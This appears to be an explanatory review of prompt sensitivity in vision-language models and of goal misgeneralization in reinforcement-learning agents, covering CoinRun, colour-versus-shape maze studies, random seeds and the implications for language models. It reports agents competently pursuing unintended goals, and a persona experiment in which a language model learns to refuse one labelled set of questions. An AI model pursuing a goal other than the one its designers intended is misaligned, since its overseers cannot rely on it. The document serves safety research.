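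The wording of a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Teker and colleagues tried nine ways of asking Qwen2-VL-7B for the ink color, and accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. The best prompt began "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" and the worst began "Ink color only". They attribute the high scores to specific, unambiguous wording, but the worst prompt seems just as specific as the best. Users therefore have to find a good prompt by testing several on images with known answers, including some in which the cues conflict.

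If different phrasings of the prompt give different answers for a new image, the user should check that image by hand. Even if they agree, the answer may still be wrong. Fathi and colleagues tried 12 phrasings on their diffusion classifier and scored the bias from 0 to 100, where 50 means the model chose the correct color and the other object's color equally often. The scores ranged from 60.5 to 82.0, so the model favored the other object's color with every phrasing.

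Warning a model that the image might contain misleading features can help. When Yang and colleagues gave this warning and asked models to describe those features before answering, accuracy on the SpuriVerse photographs rose from 35.5% to 50.0% for Llama-3.2-11B and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, with little change on ordinary questions. GPT-4o rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, but part of that gain is probably a selection effect, since almost any new prompt would fix some errors collected under the old one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the warning raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 9 points and did not help the other two models.

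Asking a model to explain its rule is less useful. Nemitz and colleagues asked models how much of an object must be a given color before they would call the object that color. For objects with a strong typical color, GPT-5-mini's answers contradicted the rule it had given in nearly 60% of cases.

With 100 known images, the standard error of each accuracy is up to 5 percentage points, so a small difference between two phrasings is weak evidence that one is better. The best score may also be partly due to chance, as with the settings of corrected models, so the user should test the chosen phrasing again on new images.

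## Reinforcement-learning agents that pursue a color

Nearly every model discussed so far takes in an image and returns an answer. A *reinforcement-learning agent* takes in an image, picks an action, receives a new image and picks again, often for hundreds of steps. It learns from a *reward*, a number that arrives after each action, such as 10 for reaching the goal of a maze and 0 for any other move. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule that turns each image into an action, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Standard training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

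V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Rewards, like labels, can leave the intended goal ambiguous. If the goal in every maze is a yellow line, a policy that heads for anything yellow earns the same return in training as one that heads for any line.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define *goal misgeneralization* as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a new setting but earns little reward, apparently because it is optimizing a different reward from the intended one. Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged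 the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a *capability failure*, the agent would instead have died or gotten stuck.

To separate the two failures formally, the researchers compare two explanations of an agent's path: it was heading for a particular square, or it was following fixed reflexes such as "turn left at a wall". They choose the explanation that makes the observed path more probable. On a small grid, a path to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while a path that mostly wandered at random had a 7% probability. The researchers generated these paths by script, so the result tests the definition rather than a trained network. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

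When a classifier calls a green zero a one, it is hard to tell whether it cannot recognize the shape or recognizes it but relies on color anyway. In either case it produces one wrong label, and the consequences depend on what people or other programs do with it. An agent that follows the wrong cue takes a series of effective steps toward the wrong object, so greater skill can make the outcome worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans ahead using a learned model of its surroundings and a biased estimate of reward. A better model of the surroundings would make it plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

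An agent can learn to pursue a color even when the designer's reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses this to distinguish the problem from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward.

### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues tested color against shape by training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then putting it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it could reach the gem only by passing through the red line. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The training reward was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so whether this counts as misgeneralization depends on which the designer wanted.

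Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the test. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent. In large mazes, this leaves each object only a few pixels wide, and the line vanished about 50% of the time, compared with 20% for the gem. An agent with no preference that went to whichever object was visible, and chose at random when both or neither were, would reach the gem first in 50% + ½(80% − 50%) = 65% of trials. Visibility could therefore account for part of the 89%, but probably not all of it.

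### Which color channel the agent uses

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with a 5 × 5 maze, no dead ends, pure colors and objects large enough for the agent to make out their shapes. Training took about 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test each one in 1,000 new mazes. They measured preference as the share of mazes in which the agent reached one object before the other. Agents step on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so a score of 80% indicates a full preference. They checked competence by counting the steps an agent took to reach an object, which is about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one.

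The first agent the researchers trained preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original study. Most of the next 100 agents did too. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line.

Their explanation starts with how a computer stores color. Pure yellow has a value of 255, the maximum, in an image's red and green channels and 0 in its blue channel. On a black background, where every channel is 0, an agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel alone. Both work perfectly in training, so the choice matters only in the tests.

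| Objects in the test | Agent that uses only the red channel | Agent that uses only the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both visible, so shape can decide | Only the gem is visible |
| Green line and yellow gem | Only the gem is visible | Both visible, so shape can decide |
| Red line and green line | Only the red line is visible | Only the green line is visible |

An agent that uses only the green channel appears to follow color in the first test, but shape in the second if it has learned anything about the shape of a line.

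To test this, the researchers trained 100 agents on black backgrounds and used each agent's preference for the green line over the red line as a measure of its channel. In a regression, this measure accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in their preference for the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56). This is good support for the channel explanation, but the red line appears in both tests, so anything else that made an agent avoid red lines would also raise the figure.

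Other results don't fit as well. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about both shape and color. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a pure red line, which is visible in only one color channel against a black background, and expected no misgeneralization. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. The researchers could not explain this, but in related tests the same agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they treated them as walls. The green component of a yellow line might have had a similar effect.

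### What the random seed changes

Agents that had learned the same task with the same procedure ended up with opposite preferences, some for a green line and others for a yellow gem. Within each batch, the agents differed only in their *random seed*, a number that determines the network's starting weights and, in these experiments, the mazes it trains on. The results therefore don't show whether the weights or the mazes matter more.

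The researchers looked for rarer differences between agents by training 512 of them to reach a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three channels, so there are more ways to solve the task. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects. Two agents seemed to ignore the blue channel, since they did not prefer the white line to a yellow one. Another did worse than a random agent when both objects were lines in a single-channel color. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable.

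With 1,000 mazes per test, the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so these strong preferences are not measurement noise. Their frequency is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

### Agents that followed shape

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue. Their 8 × 8 mazes contained black, red or blue objects shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of them on a second object, producing another 96 agents. For testing, they added green and two new shapes, making 24 objects, and ran 100 trials with each of the 276 possible pairs.

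The agents' preferences were coherent. The researchers gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo formula from chess ratings, in which the probability of choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)). Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequently chosen object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. But coherence doesn't require a sophisticated goal, since an agent that responded only to the brightness of one color channel would also be highly coherent.

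On average, shape influenced the choices more than color, but the influence of individual features varied widely. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the color of the walls, had the least influence.

Preferences from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favored blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one, which resembles gradient starvation.

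#### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's model, called *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers, w. An object's value is φ · Sw, where φ lists its color and shape and the matrix S describes how readily each feature gains value and how features affect one another. Objects with higher values are more likely to be chosen. The model simulates each training stage by adjusting w to make the goal more likely to be reached, until the goal's value arrives at a fixed target, 1/τ. For a goal with features φ, full convergence gives

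w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

Only the shortfall from the target produces any learning, and the goal's features share it in proportion to their strengths. The fitted strengths are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 9 for cross, and the target is 1.43. If values start at zero and interactions between features are ignored, the formula gives these values:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
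|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.96 |

In the third row, red already accounts for 0.81 of the target when the second stage begins, so the cross gains less than half the value it gets when trained alone. The second stage doesn't change the diamond's value. Reversing the order of the stages raises the cross's value from 0.42 to 0.96, and Brown and Young's agents also tended to value crosses more when crosses came first.

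The full model uses the same 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. On training histories left out of the fitting, it achieved nearly nine tenths of the reduction in error, relative to random guessing, that was possible for any model with additive feature values. When fitted only to single-stage agents, it also predicted two-stage agents fairly well. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order has a real effect but explains little of the overall variation.

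The researchers trained each agent with only one random seed. Averages over many agents reduce the seed's influence, but a result for one agent, such as the red diamond case, might change if they retrained it.

### Why the studies disagree

Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to a general tendency of convolutional networks. That tendency can't explain the difference between the studies, because all three used convolutional networks and the same training algorithm, PPO.

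Low resolution probably contributed to the original result, since a line only a few pixels in size has hardly any shape. But it doesn't explain why Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found color preferences, because each square of their maze was about 13 pixels wide in the agent's image, not much less than the 16 pixels in Brown and Young's.

The choice of objects affects the result more than the averages suggest. In Brown and Young's fitted model, red and blue are both stronger than diamond, so a study that used only diamonds might have concluded that color dominates. Black also lowers the average for color, and excluding it shrinks the gap between the average strengths of the trained shapes and colors by about 40%.

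The background could matter too, because it determines which objects are visible in the same channel. On black, a red object is visible only in the red channel and a blue one only in the blue channel, so an agent that uses only one of these channels can't see the other object. Brown and Young's mazes had black walls and a gray agent, so the floor was presumably white. On white, red and blue objects both appear as dark patches in the green channel. An agent that used only that channel would get the same image from a red cross and a blue cross, so it could tell objects apart only by shape.

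None of the studies tested this explanation, and they also differed in network design, rewards and amount of training. Training the same network separately on black floors and on white floors, with several seeds for each, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the background.

### Testing and training an agent

A developer should train and test several seeds before drawing conclusions about a training method. If each preference arises in half of all seeds, a group of five agents has a 94% chance of including both. For a 95% chance of finding a behavior that occurs in one seed out of 10, a developer needs 29 agents, and for one that occurs in one out of 500, about 1,500. Most developers can't train enough agents to find such rare behaviors, so they should also test the particular agent they plan to deploy.

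Tests of whether an agent prefers color or shape should vary how color is encoded, for example by changing the background or using objects visible in different color channels. If an agent switches from color to shape when only the background changes, it has no general preference for either.

Tests also have to distinguish between the candidate goals. In CoinRun, "move right" and "go to the end wall" predict the same behavior unless the agent can pass through the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made this possible, the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Yet the *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values at the wall, so inferring the goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

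The most direct remedy is to include training levels in which the goals differ. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that such levels had to make up about 10% of the training levels in two maze environments and 1% in a third.

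Including only a small share of levels that separate the goals can fail for the same reason that 50 conflict digits in a thousand do. If returns range from 0 to 1 and these levels make up a share α of the total, an agent that fails all of them loses at most α of its average return. Training that stops within α of the best possible return may therefore settle on the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead select levels by *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on exactly the levels that separate the goals, so it trains on them more often.

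In one environment, selecting levels by regret reduced the necessary share of separating levels from about 10% to 1%. In the most complex environment, the more flexible of the two selection methods did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own results. Selection also can't find separating levels if none occur, as in the yellow-line mazes. A designer who wants the agent to pursue lines would have to add mazes with yellow gems and red lines, and reward only the lines.

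### How far the mazes bear on large models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin-collecting agent to explain how general-purpose AI could acquire unintended goals. The maze experiments support the point that a correct reward may not determine what an agent does outside its training environment. Their details are less likely to carry over to general-purpose AI, because the agents are small networks trained from scratch on one task and their channel preferences depend on pure colors that are rare in photographs.

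There is some evidence that seeds matter in language models too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in the most extreme case, fine-tuning a small Llama model on the same data gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Such differences may be smaller in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that when larger models were trained with different seeds, their word predictions grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. But similar predictions on ordinary text don't guarantee similar behavior in unfamiliar situations.

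In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model two personas. One answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and the other did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labeled A alone then raised accuracy on those questions from 40% to 63% and lowered it on questions labeled B from 40% to zero, although the questions themselves were identical. The same pattern appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters. Because the researchers deliberately trained both personas into the model, the experiment shows that this generalization failure can happen, but not how likely it is in ordinary training.

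Brown and Young hope to apply their predictive method to language models. Their research agenda, *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* (2026), acknowledges that nobody has directly shown that a language model's training history predicts its preferences in this way. It names scaling as the main uncertainty.
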